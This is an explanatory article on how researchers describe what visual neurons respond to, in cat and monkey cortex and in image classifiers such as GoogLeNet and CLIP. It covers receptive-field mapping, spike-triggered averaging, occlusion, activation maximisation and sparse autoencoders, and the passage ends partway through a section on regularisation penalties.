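# Visualising what vision neurons respond to, and replacing the human reader with language models

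## What it means to say what a neuron responds to

Neurons in an animal's visual cortex and artificial neurons in image-recognition software both react strongly to some images and weakly, or not at all, to others. To say what a neuron responds to is to state which images excite it and what those images share, such as an edge at a certain angle, a patch of fur, or the front of a car. Neuroscientists have studied this in living cells for most of a century, and computer scientists began studying it in artificial networks around 2010. Computers can now easily produce pictures that show what excites a neuron. Traditionally, a person looked at each neuron's pictures and decided what they had in common. In the 2020s, language models began to do this too.

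### From pixels to activations

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. The picture enters as a block of numbers, three for every pixel (red, green and blue). Each layer of the network computes a new block of numbers from the block before it, and the last block holds the category scores. The element that computes one of these numbers is a neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and in a typical convolutional network replaces a negative total with zero:

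activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The activation is the neuron's output for that image, and it plays the part that the firing rate plays for a biological neuron.

In a convolutional network, each neuron takes its inputs from a small patch of the previous layer's output, or of the image itself in the first layer. Stanford CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)* uses the example of an image 32 pixels square with three colour channels. A first-layer neuron that covers a 5-by-5 patch needs 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights and one bias. The network applies these 76 numbers, called a filter, at every position in the image, on the assumption that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting elsewhere. This produces a grid of activations, one for each position, called a channel. Twelve filters produce twelve channels, and each filter in the next layer takes input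 from all twelve. Because each layer combines patches of the one before, a neuron deep in the network depends on a much larger region of the original image than a neuron near the start. The region a neuron depends on is called its receptive field.

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, a network with 22 layers that takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and outputs 1,000 category scores. Its block of layers labelled 4a, which later work calls mixed4a, outputs 512 channels on a grid of 14 by 14 positions. That makes 100,352 neurons but only 512 different filters, so researchers usually study channels rather than single neurons. A unit is one neuron or one channel, treated as a single thing to explain. Since a channel gives a grid of numbers for each image, researchers reduce the grid to one number, for instance by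 averaging it.

Training sets the filters by adjusting the weights little by little until the scores agree with the labels of the training images. These labels give only the category of each picture, so the engineers who build a classifier have no list of what its channels detect. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* describes a well-established general pattern in which early layers detect edges and simple textures, later layers detect more complex textures and patterns, and the last convolutional layers detect objects or parts of objects. Someone still has to examine a particular channel to find out what it detects.

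Besides GoogLeNet, a few other networks and one dataset recur in this research. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and the version most researchers use for training has 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network of 50 layers in which each block adds its result to its own input, which makes very deep networks easier to train. Vision transformers use patches of the image instead of sliding filters. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes how such a network cuts the image into patches that do not overlap, encodes each patch as a list of numbers (a token), and adds one extra token that later serves as the output. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, which OpenAI trained to place a picture and its matching caption close together in a shared space of numbers. Its image network is often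 a vision transformer.

### Gathering, describing, testing

Explaining a unit takes three steps. A researcher gathers images that reveal the unit's behaviour, describes what they have in common, and tests the description on images not used to form it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) instead divides the work into decomposition, description and validation. This scheme starts earlier, because decomposition means choosing which parts to explain. Researchers who explain channels often make that choice by default. It is not always a good choice, because some channels are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

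Gathering images that strongly activate a unit has long been automatic. The simplest method is to run a large set of probe images through the network, record the unit's activation for each, and keep the images with the highest activations, called the top-activating images. Each pass through the network computes the activations of all its units, so searching ImageNet for thousands of channels takes hardly more computation than searching for one. The alternative is to build an image from noise by adjusting its pixels until the unit responds strongly.

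Describing what a neuron responded to required a person. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014), software picked out the 60 images that most strongly activated a unit and cropped them to the regions responsible. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then named the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit it, and sorted the theme into one of six kinds, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. The workers also had to reject three planted images that did not activate the unit, which screened out people who were clicking at random.

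The amount of work in a complete study depends on how one counts. The nine main blocks of GoogLeNet have 5,488 output channels in total, going by the dimensions that Szegedy and colleagues list. The online journal Distill counts around 10,000 unique neurons, presumably because it includes layers inside and outside those blocks. When it launched a series of articles on the network, it judged that number small enough for a group effort. But *Learned Features* estimates that viewing optimised images for the strongest and weakest responses of each channel, plus eight photographs per channel, would mean looking at more than 50,000 pictures.

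Software can now write the description too, so nobody has to look at the unit's images. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which researchers give the top-activating images to a language model that accepts pictures and ask it what they share. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) automated all three steps for neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys, using a digital twin (a network that predicts the recorded neurons' responses to any image) in place of the animal.

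Testing falls between the other two in the effort it takes. A unit's activation on a new image is easy to compute, but a person or a model must also judge whether the description applies to that image. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that having three people judge every image in the dataset would cost about $600 for one description of one unit. Most earlier studies avoided this expense by asking people only whether the description fit the images that activated the unit most. This test is weak because it leaves out images that fit the description but don't activate the unit. For example, a unit that responds only to golden retrievers would pass under the description "dogs", since all its top images show dogs. A sound test also checks whether images that fit the description activate the unit, and it includes moderate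 activations as well as the highest ones.

### One unit from start to finish

Suppose a channel in the middle of GoogLeNet responds to dog fur, and nobody knows this yet. A researcher runs ImageNet through the network and sorts the photographs by how strongly they activate the channel. The top 60 are nearly all dogs, many facing the camera.

The photographs cannot show whether the neuron responds to dog heads, the obvious description, or to something that tends to appear with them. *Learned Features* describes a channel whose strongest images contain a dog and a tennis ball, so the channel might respond to the dog, the ball or both. Photographers like faces, so the fur in the top 60 is mostly around a pair of eyes. ImageNet also overrepresents dogs, which make up about a hundred of its thousand categories.

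To test "dog heads" against "dog fur", the researcher needs images that fit one description but not the other, such as a close-up of a dog's shaggy flank and a hairless dog seen from the front. If the flank excites the channel and the hairless dog's face does not, "dog heads" is wrong and "dog fur" replaces it. The researcher can then test the new description with images of a fur hat, a long-haired cat and a brown carpet, which would show how specific the response is to dogs.

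In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) revised their description of a real channel, unit 143 of mixed4a, in much the same way. A single optimised image showed two eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested the top of a dog's head. They then optimised several images at once, with a penalty for resembling one another. Some of these had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upward, so they widened the description to fur texture. Photographs from the dataset broadly supported this description, though one that activated the unit showed a spoon whose texture and colour were close enough to dog fur.

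A unit that responds to both dog fur and the spoon could be called a fur detector that makes mistakes, or a detector of a brownish, streaky texture that in ImageNet nearly always belongs to dogs. The two descriptions make the same predictions on most photographs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) remarks that researchers lack clear language for distinguishing an object detector from a texture detector that closely tracks an object, and attributes part of the field's disagreement over what units detect to that gap. The texture description is better for predicting activations because it accounts for the unit's response to the spoon, though most people shown the same photographs would still write "dog fur".

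### Explaining a unit and explaining a decision

Another family of methods, attribution, starts from one image and tries to identify which parts of it produced the network's response. If a classifier labels a photograph of a husky as a wolf, for example, an attribution method returns a map that highlights the influential pixels. The map may show that the snow behind the animal influenced the label more than the animal did. One common way to make such a map is to compute how much a small change in each pixel would change the wolf score.

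The map covers only this photograph of a husky on snow. It doesn't show whether snow matters in other photographs, or which channels carry the information. A description of a unit, such as "responds to snow", applies to every image the network might receive, but on its own it doesn't show whether the unit influenced the network's verdict on the husky. Sharkey and colleagues associate the first line of research with why a model made a particular decision, and the second with how it solves a general class of problems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that different attribution methods can produce maps that give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that researchers have found some methods whose results hardly change when the network's parameters do.

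The two can be used together. When attribution is applied to a unit's activation instead of a category score, it marks the part of each top-activating image that excited the unit, which makes it easier to find what the images have in common. Some older papers use "feature visualisation" for what is now called attribution.

### Units with several meanings

Unlike the dog-fur channel, many units do not fit a single description. A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things, and the standard example is channel 55 of GoogLeNet's layer mixed4e. Olah and colleagues report in *Zoom In* that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They rule out a subtle property shared by cats and cars, because the optimised images show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately. Three years earlier, *Feature Visualization*, which shares two authors with *Zoom In*, had listed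 cats, foxes and cars for the same channel, so even practised readers can draw up different lists for one unit.

The usual explanation for why training produces polysemantic units is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more things than it has neurons by spreading each over several neurons. In GoogLeNet, Olah and colleagues found a channel that detected cars from wheels at the bottom of its input region and windows at the top. In the next layer, the car signal was spread over several channels that mainly detected dogs. Cars and dogs seldom appear together, so later layers can still distinguish them, and the network doesn't need a separate channel for cars. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis, at least for large language models, and that polysemantic units can also arise when there are enough neurons to represent everything separately.

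Polysemantic units undermine each of the three steps. The top-activating images may all show cats because cats excite the unit a little more than cars do. Given a mixture, a person or a language model will tend to describe the majority or use a vague phrase that covers everything. A description that names only one of the meanings will fail on the others when someone tests it.

One response is to stop explaining neurons and explain directions instead. A direction is a weighted combination of all the neurons in a layer, and a sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that searches for useful ones. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, applied the method to CLIP. Write v for the list of a layer's activations on one image. An encoder converts v into a longer list of feature activations f₁, f₂, and so on. A decoder then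 tries to rebuild v from them, by adding up one fixed direction for each feature in proportion to its activation. In the simplest version, training minimises

‖v − v̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

where v̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilding. The second penalises activity, so that for any given image most features stay at zero, and the number λ sets the balance between the two. A sparse autoencoder feature is one of the resulting directions. The hope is that each stands for one thing, because a few features with clear meanings are an economical way to rebuild an image's activations.

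In CLIP the hope was partly fulfilled. Pach and colleagues scored each unit by how much the images that activate it resemble one another, up to a maximum of 1. In the layers they examined, the best original neuron scored 0.01. With one type of autoencoder that had as many features as the layer had neurons, the best feature scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the layer. With 64 times as many features, the best reached 1.00. These scores are for the best units of each kind, so they are weak evidence about a typical feature. The score matches human judgement reasonably well. When people were asked which of two sets of images was more uniform, they agreed with the score in 79% of 1,000 questions, though in only 56% when the two scores were nearly equal.

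Features have drawbacks. Unlike neurons, which are part of the network, they depend on how someone trained the autoencoder, and Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may be illusory or have no causal role in what the network does. There are also far more features to describe, since a layer of 1,000 neurons has 64,000 of them at 64 features per neuron.

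## Receptive-field mapping in animals and in networks

Experimenters can only study a living visual neuron by showing the animal something and counting the electrical pulses, called spikes, that the neuron fires, because they cannot read its weights. The oldest way to describe the neuron from these counts is to map its receptive field, which means finding where in the visual field light changes the firing rate, and whether light at each place raises or lowers it.

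### Spots, slits and a strip of tape

In the early 1950s the physiologist Stephen Kuffler shone small spots of light on the cat's retina and recorded from ganglion cells, whose fibres carry signals out of the eye. These cells had round receptive fields. In some cells, light in the centre raised the firing rate and light in the surrounding ring lowered it, while in others the effects were reversed. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who worked in Kuffler's laboratory, applied the same method to the primary visual cortex (also called striate cortex or V1), the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes.

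*Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1959) describes recordings from 24 anaesthetised cats. A drug kept the animals' eyes still, and a sharpened tungsten wire in the cortex picked up the spikes of single cells. The experimenters shone a spot of light, often 1 degree of visual angle across, on one place after another for about a second each. They marked a cross where light made the cell fire more and a triangle where it suppressed firing. One cell's map was a vertical strip of triangles, 1 degree wide and 4 degrees long, with crosses on both sides. A spot that covered the whole field had no effect because excitation and inhibition cancelled.

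A map of a cell's excitatory and inhibitory regions explains why the cell responds to lines at one angle. One cell had a vertical excitatory strip with inhibitory regions on either side, and it fired strongly to a vertical slit of light measuring 1 degree by 8 degrees. A horizontal slit of the same size produced no response, even though it crossed the excitatory strip, because most of it fell on the inhibitory regions.

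Hubel and Wiesel discovered this preference for orientation by accident. Hubel (1981), in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, recalls that for about a month the cortical cells did not respond to their spots and rings. Then they recorded from one cell for nine hours. They got nothing for the first three or four hours, but later the cell began to fire rapidly as they slid a glass slide with a black dot on it into the apparatus. The cell was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it did so only within a narrow range of angles. Their planned stimuli were all round, so they could not have revealed a preference for orientation. Any mapping experiment can likewise reveal only the preferences that its chosen stimuli bring out.

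The work was slow. Hubel and Wiesel recorded from several hundred cells for the 1959 paper but based its findings on 45, observing each for two to nine hours. That comes to between 90 and 405 hours of recording.

In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) reported on 303 cells from 40 cats and classed 233 of them as simple. A simple cell has separate excitatory and inhibitory regions with straight borders between them. The effects of light add up within a region and cancel between opposing regions, so a map made with spots predicts roughly how the cell will respond to other shapes. The count of simple cells may be too high, because Hubel and Wiesel studied 117 of the 233 mainly with moving stimuli and thought that some might have shown complex properties on further study.

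They called the other 70 cells complex. They often could not map these cells with spots, and the maps they could make did not predict the responses. One cell did not respond to round spots of any size, but by trial and error they found that it responded to a thin horizontal slit. Widening the slit weakened the response, whereas a wider slit should have strengthened it if light added up as it does in a simple cell. Another cell responded only weakly to anything they projected, but fired vigorously when they held a dark strip, such as a piece of black tape, against the bright screen. The strip could be anywhere in an area about 5 degrees square, as long as it was within 10 degrees of horizontal. Finding a cell's receptive field and best stimulus occasionally took several hours.

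Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a simple cell adds up the signals of cells whose round fields lie along a line, and that a complex cell combines simple cells with the same orientation at slightly different positions. In 1981 Hubel still described the exact connections behind orientation preference as unknown. Wurtz (2009), in *Recounting the impact of Hubel and Wiesel*, describes recording from awake monkeys trained to hold their gaze on a target. Like the anaesthetised cats Hubel and Wiesel had studied, the monkeys had simple and complex cells, and spots of light were enough to map the simple ones.

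### The spike-triggered average

Hubel and Wiesel chose each stimulus by judgement, in response to what the cell had just done. A later method uses random stimuli and a formula instead. The screen shows a flickering checkerboard, and in every frame the computer draws the brightness of each square independently from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. This is white noise. Chichilnisky (2001), in *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses*, divides the recording into short time bins. Write sₜ for the list of brightness values shown just before bin t, each measured as a difference from the mean, and fₜ for the number of spikes in that bin. The spike-triggered average is

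a = (s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + s_T f_T) / (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_T)

The spike-triggered average is the sum of the stimuli, each weighted by the number of spikes that followed it, divided by the total number of spikes. A square of the stimulus that does not affect the neuron is bright before a spike as often as it is dark, so its average is close to zero. A square that excites the neuron tends to be bright before spikes, so its average is positive.

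The average has a more exact meaning if the neuron works in two stages. In the first, it multiplies each brightness value by a weight and adds up the products, which gives w·s, where the list of weights w is the neuron's linear filter. In the second, some function N converts this sum into a firing rate, for instance by producing no spikes until the sum passes a threshold:

expected spikes = N(w·s)

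Chichilnisky shows that under white noise a is proportional to w, whatever the shape of N, provided the average does not vanish. The proof relies on the symmetry of Gaussian white noise. If each stimulus is drawn as an arrow in a space with one dimension per brightness value, arrows of equal length are equally likely, whatever their direction. Reflecting any stimulus s across the line along w therefore gives an equally likely stimulus s*. Because w·s = w·s*, the two produce the same number of spikes on average. When they are added, the parts perpendicular to w cancel and only the part along w remains. Every stimulus has such a partner, so the whole sum, and therefore a, lies along w.

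This formula would not work with photographs, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar brightness. A pixel that does not affect the neuron would get a high average just because it is next to one that does.

Once the filter is known, the experimenter can estimate N from the same recording by computing a·s for every time bin, grouping bins with similar values, and averaging the spike counts in each group. The method also suits recordings from many neurons at once because the same noise sequence works for all of them, whereas Hubel and Wiesel had to adapt their stimuli to one cell. For a ganglion cell from a macaque's retina, Chichilnisky's average stimulus showed a bright patch with a faint darker ring about 45 milliseconds before the spike, much like the fields Kuffler had found with spots. The average showed no pattern earlier than about 200 milliseconds before the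 spike, so the cell's response did not depend on anything before then.

In primary visual cortex, the filters of simple cells look like a few parallel stripes, alternately excitatory and inhibitory, that fade towards the edges. The Gabor function describes this pattern compactly:

g(x, y) = A · exp(−x′²/2σ₁² − y′²/2σ₂²) · cos(2πfx′ + φ)

Here x′ and y′ are distances from the centre of the field, measured across and along the stripes. The cosine produces the stripes, f sets how closely they are spaced, and the exponential makes them fade over the distances σ₁ and σ₂. The phase φ shifts the stripes sideways under this envelope. At φ = 0 there is an excitatory strip in the middle with inhibitory flanks. At φ = 90° an excitatory and an inhibitory region lie side by side, which suits an edge. Hubel and Wiesel had drawn both layouts by hand. In 1987 Jones and Palmer fitted Gabor functions to maps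 of simple cells in the cat and found a good match. Eight numbers (A, two for the position of the centre, one for the angle of the stripes, σ₁, σ₂, f and φ) can therefore replace a map of several hundred values and describe what the cell responds to, so nobody has to put a picture into words.

### When the average is zero

Suppose a neuron receives input from only two pixels. Its filter subtracts the right pixel from the left, and the number of spikes it fires is the square of the filter's output. When the left pixel is +1 and the right is −1, the output is 2. When they are the other way round, the output is −2. The neuron fires four spikes in both cases and none when the pixels are equal. The spike-triggered average is then (4 × 1 + 4 × (−1)) / 8 = 0 for the left pixel and also 0 for the right, so the neuron's map is blank even though it responds to a difference between the pixels.

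The same happens with any filter whose output is squared, because each stimulus and its negative produce equal responses and cancel. Many complex cells behave roughly like this, responding to a bright bar and a dark bar alike. Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues (2006), in *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, explain the remedy, which is to examine how the stimuli before spikes are spread out as well as where their average lies. The spike-triggered covariance is

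C = [(s₁ − a)(s₁ − a)ᵀ + … + (s_N − a)(s_N − a)ᵀ] / (N − 1)

where s₁ to s_N are now the stimuli that preceded each of the N spikes, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that each product is a square table with one entry for every pair of pixels. From C one can calculate the variance of these stimuli in any direction and compare it with the variance of all the stimuli shown. The directions that stand out are eigenvectors of C. For the squaring neuron, if the noise has a variance of 1, the stimuli that precede spikes have a variance of 3 along the filter and 1 in every other direction, so the filter is easy to find. A direction in which the variance has shrunk can indicate a pattern that suppresses firing.

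The covariance method requires strictly Gaussian noise, while the average needs only noise that favours no direction. When a neuron combines several filters, the covariance method finds the space they span but cannot determine which filters in that space the neuron uses. Schwartz and colleagues describe how researchers have applied the method, despite these limits, to neurons in insects, songbirds, the vertebrate retina and the mammalian cortex.

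### Why higher visual areas have no such formula

Both calculations assume that the response depends on one or a few weighted sums of the pixels. But some neurons further along the visual pathway respond to faces, for example, over a wide range of positions. A pixel that has to be bright when the face is on the left may have to be dark when it is on the right, so no single set of weights describes the cell. More filters could in principle cover more positions, but Schwartz and colleagues note that a typical recording contains enough data to estimate the final function freely for only one or two filters. With more filters, they note, the experimenter has to assume more about the function's form.

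The tables also become very large. In Chichilnisky's example of a colour display with 256 pixels, a 15-frame stimulus consists of 11,520 numbers. The average has the same number of entries, and the covariance has about 66 million distinct ones. White noise is also a poor stimulus for these cells because it almost never resembles a face, so the cells hardly fire and there is little to average.

More general formulas expand the response into a series of terms for single pixels, pairs, triples and so on, and in theory can describe almost any neuron. Chichilnisky points out that they need very large data sets and that the higher terms are difficult to interpret. Researchers who study higher visual areas have therefore mostly kept searching for effective stimuli, as Hubel and Wiesel did with their tape, and lately they have used computers to synthesise the images.

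### The receptive field of an artificial unit

A unit in the first layer of an image classifier exactly matches the neuron in Chichilnisky's model, with an N that replaces negative totals with zero. Its filter does not have to be estimated because the weights are stored in a file, and the pattern that excites it most is a copy of those weights. The input to deeper units passes through many such stages, so these units present the same difficulty as neurons in higher visual areas. The region of the image that can affect a deeper unit is still easy to calculate.

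This region depends on the width of each layer's filters, k, and on the stride, s, which is the number of positions a filter moves between one output and the next. If r(l) is the width in pixels of the receptive field in layer l, and r(0) = 1 for a single pixel, then

r(l) = r(l − 1) + (k(l) − 1) × s(1) × s(2) × … × s(l − 1)

A filter of width k covers k neighbouring outputs of the layer below, so its receptive field is k − 1 steps wider than that of a single output in that layer. The length of each step in pixels is the product of the strides of all earlier layers. For example, a network might have three layers of 3-by-3 filters, the first with stride 2 and the others with stride 1. Units in the first layer have receptive fields 1 + 2 = 3 pixels wide. Each step in the second and third layers is 2 pixels long, so the fields there are 3 + 2 × 2 = 7 and 7 + 2 × 2 = 11 pixels wide. If every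 stride were 1, the three widths would be 3, 5 and 7 pixels.

Pooling layers, which shrink the grid by merging neighbouring values, count in the same way. The fields in GoogLeNet's layer mixed4a are between 107 and 171 pixels wide, calculated from the layer sizes published by Szegedy and colleagues. The width depends on which of the layer's parallel branches a channel belongs to. The layer is less than halfway through the network, but its units already take input from much of the 224-pixel-wide picture.

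The term "effective receptive field" has more than one meaning. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) uses it for the whole region of the image that can influence a neuron, and reserves "receptive field" for the patch of the previous layer to which the neuron connects. Most researchers follow *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017), which calls that whole region the theoretical receptive field and uses "effective receptive field" only for the part whose pixels have a non-negligible influence on the neuron.

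Influence is uneven because more routes connect central pixels to the unit. For a single row of pixels and three layers of width 3 with stride 1, the theoretical field is 7 pixels wide, and the numbers of routes from these pixels to the unit are 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1. In a two-dimensional image, the horizontal and vertical counts multiply, which gives 49 routes from the central pixel and 1 from each corner. If all the weights are equal, the central pixel has 49 times the influence of a corner pixel.

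As layers are added, this distribution approaches a Gaussian. Luo and colleagues show that for n layers with equal weights and kernel width k, its standard deviation is √(n(k² − 1)/12). With 20 layers of kernel width 3, the theoretical field is 41 pixels wide and the standard deviation is 3.7 pixels. With 80 layers, the field is 161 pixels wide and the standard deviation is 7.3 pixels. Quadrupling the depth makes the theoretical field about four times as wide, but the region with real influence only twice as wide.

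The proof covers simplified networks, so Luo and colleagues also measured influence in trained ones, using the pixel-by-pixel calculation behind many attribution maps, which takes one backward pass through the network. In a network that labels every part of a street scene, units near the output had a theoretical field 505 pixels wide. Their effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 after it, or roughly 7% of the theoretical area. The proportion will differ in other networks, since this one had connections that skip layers, which make the effective field smaller. Still, cropping a unit's top-activating images to the theoretical field will probably include many pixels that hardly affected the unit.

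### Mapping by covering things up

Occlusion shows which part of a picture a unit depends on. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014), Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded a channel's activation and the classifier's score for the correct category at each position. If covering a region lowers the activation, the unit depended on something there. The cat experiments did the reverse, adding light to an otherwise plain field. Occlusion also avoids the problem that complex cells caused, because the picture already excites the unit before anything is covered.

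Zhou and colleagues, who paid workers to name the themes of units, also used small occluding patches to find which regions mattered in the images that most activated each unit. They averaged the resulting maps to estimate the unit's receptive field. These fields were much smaller than the theoretical receptive fields, particularly in later layers, which agrees with what Luo and colleagues later derived. The network had learned only to classify scenes, without object labels, but many of its units responded to particular objects. Its activations could therefore be used to locate objects while it identified the scene.

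Occlusion takes more computation than a backward pass. Moving an 11-pixel patch across a 224-pixel image in steps of 3 pixels takes 72 positions in each direction, or 5,184 passes through the network for one photograph. The results also depend on the patch. A grey square has edges of its own, which may excite some units. A small patch can miss a feature that appears twice. If either of a dog's eyes is enough to activate a unit, covering one changes little, and someone reading the map may conclude that eyes don't matter.

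### Where is not what

A simple cell roughly adds up light and dark according to its receptive-field map, so one map shows both where the cell's input comes from and what excites it. For most other units, knowing where the input comes from is not enough to tell what excites them. The cell that responded to black tape had a field about 5 degrees square, but the tape had to be horizontal, which could not be inferred from the field's size and shape. In a convolutional network, the theoretical field is even less informative about a unit, because every channel in the same branch of a layer has a field of the same size, whatever it detects.

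Occlusion narrows down which part of an image the dog-fur channel responds to. But if that part is the dog's flank, the channel could be responding to the coat's texture, its colour or the outline of the body. Finding out requires changing what is in that region. Hubel and Wiesel did this by hand, one slit or strip at a time, but in a network a computer can do it by adjusting the pixels.

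## Making an image that excites a neuron

Searching a dataset for the images that most activate a unit is an optimisation problem needlessly restricted to pictures that already exist. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) removed this restriction by having a computer start from random pixels and change them to increase the unit's activation. The result is an optimised image. They called the method activation maximisation, and many later researchers call it feature visualisation.

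### Climbing the gradient

The method relies on the gradient of the activation with respect to the image. This is a list with one entry for every pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which the activation would rise if that value rose slightly. Backpropagation, the calculation used to train networks, produces the whole list in one backward pass. During training the weights change, whereas here they stay fixed and the image changes. The steps are:

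1. Fill an image x with random values.
2. Run it through the network to get the unit's activation, a(x).
3. Run backwards through the network to get the gradient, ∂a/∂x.
4. Replace x with x + ε · ∂a/∂x, where ε is a small number that sets the step size.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the activation has levelled off or after a fixed number of rounds.

The method must also limit the pixel values, because raising the contrast often raises the activation without changing the pattern. Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after every step so that its length (the square root of the sum of its squared values) matched the average in the dataset.

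A unit with two inputs, weights of 3 and 4, and no bias has activation a = 3x₁ + 4x₂ and gradient (3, 4) everywhere. Among inputs of length 1, (1, 0) gives an activation of 3 and (0, 1) gives 4. The best is (0.6, 0.8), which gives 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Suppose a search starts at (1, 0), and each step adds 0.1 times the gradient and then rescales the input to length 1. The activation rises from 3 to 4.04, 4.56 and 4.80 in the first three steps and then approaches 5.

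Here, as for any linear unit, the best input is the list of weights divided by its own length. Spike-triggered averaging with white noise recovers the same direction, (3, 4). Averaging takes a long recording, but it works in animals because it doesn't require knowing the weights. When the weights are known, the gradient gives the direction without any recording.

If the unit replaces negative totals with zero, the search can get stuck, because the gradient is zero wherever the total is negative and the image doesn't change. Erhan and colleagues avoided this by maximising the total itself.

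### Choosing what to maximise

Maximising a single neuron at one grid position changes only the pixels in its receptive field. Researchers more often maximise a channel, summed over all positions, which tends to fill the image with a repeated pattern. *Feature Visualization* used the channel objective for most of its pictures. Maximising the squared activations of an entire layer exaggerates whatever the layer already responds to, and Google used this objective to make its DeepDream pictures.

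For a category such as "ladybird", there are two candidates. One is the class score. The other is the probability that the network calculates from all the scores with the softmax function:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … )

Suppose there are only two classes, and the ladybird scores 2 while the other class scores 0. The softmax then gives the ladybird a probability of 0.88. Raising its score to 4 lifts the probability to 0.98, but so does lowering the other score to −2. An image optimised for probability may therefore contain little of the ladybird and much that lowers the scores of other classes. Olah and his co-authors report that, in their experience, optimising the score gave better pictures, though they say this may also be because the softmax is harder to optimise.

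*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) gives a reason to prefer the softmax. An image that maximises the score for "hartebeest", an African antelope, shows what excites that unit, but it is likely to excite the "impala" unit strongly as well, because the animals look alike. Maximising the softmax instead favours features that distinguish the hartebeest, so the image shows what excites its unit more than the other class units.

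### One run finds one answer

Now suppose the two-input unit squares its output, so that a = (3x₁ + 4x₂)². Two inputs of length 1 maximise the output, (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8), and both give 25. Optimisation can find these inputs even though the unit's spike-triggered average is zero. But each search finds only one of them. A search that starts at (1, 0) climbs to the first and one that starts at (−1, 0) climbs to the second, and neither result shows that the other exists. If the inputs were pictures, one might be a bright bar and the other a dark bar, and a person who saw only the first would describe the unit as a detector of bright bars.

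Repeating the search from new random starts solves the problem for this unit. The chance that nine starts all lead to the same answer is 1 in 256. Erhan and colleagues used nine starts for each unit in small networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12 by 12 pixel patches of photographs, and most starts led to roughly the same pattern. With 20 by 20 pixel patches, the searches no longer led to a single pattern.

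In larger networks, getting similar images from different random starts is weak evidence that a unit responds to only one kind of thing. Nguyen and colleagues report that this happens often, and they treat it as an obstacle to finding everything a unit responds to. One unit in CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, responded to both human and lion faces.

A unit can also respond almost as strongly to a continuous range of images as it does to its best one. Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, studied units whose output depends on products of pairs of pixels, for which the best image can be calculated directly. After training on moving 16-by-16-pixel views of natural images, most units had a striped Gabor pattern as their best image. Berkes and Wiskott then changed each pattern in the directions that reduced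 the response most slowly. For one unit, sliding the stripes by a quarter of a cycle left 99.6% of the maximum response, which is how a complex cell behaves. Stanford's *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances for Tiled Convolutional Neural Networks* extends the analysis to other kinds of network by approximating the response near its peak with a quadratic function. For one unit in that study, the best pattern could shift, turn or change size with little loss of response.

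Berkes and Wiskott also warn that the best image may be unlike anything the unit normally receives, in which case other images may matter more to its behaviour on ordinary inputs. An activation far outside the usual range is one sign of this. This happens routinely in large classifiers.

### Why plain optimisation gives noise

On a modern classifier, the five steps alone produce fine speckle that excites the unit strongly but does not resemble any recognisable object. Nguyen and colleagues show one such image, which CaffeNet classifies as a bell pepper.

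Part of the reason is the number of pixels. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, and tiny changes to each, all chosen to raise the activation, can add up to a large increase. Photographs rarely vary in such a coordinated way, so training does little to stop the network from responding to these changes. Adversarial examples exploit the same sensitivity. They are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a classifier gives them the wrong label.

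The structure of the network also adds a pattern to the image. When a filter 3 pixels wide moves along a row 2 pixels at a time, every second pixel falls under two neighbouring filter positions, and the pixels between fall under only one. If the weights are equal, the gradient is twice as large at every second pixel, and in two dimensions the ratio reaches four to one. Each step of the search adds this grid to the image. *Feature Visualization* describes such strides, together with pooling layers, as an important source of the noise, but says that nobody fully understands the noise.

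### Penalties, shifts and waves

One remedy is to subtract a penalty for images that look unnatural, so that the computer maximises

a(x) − λ · R(x)

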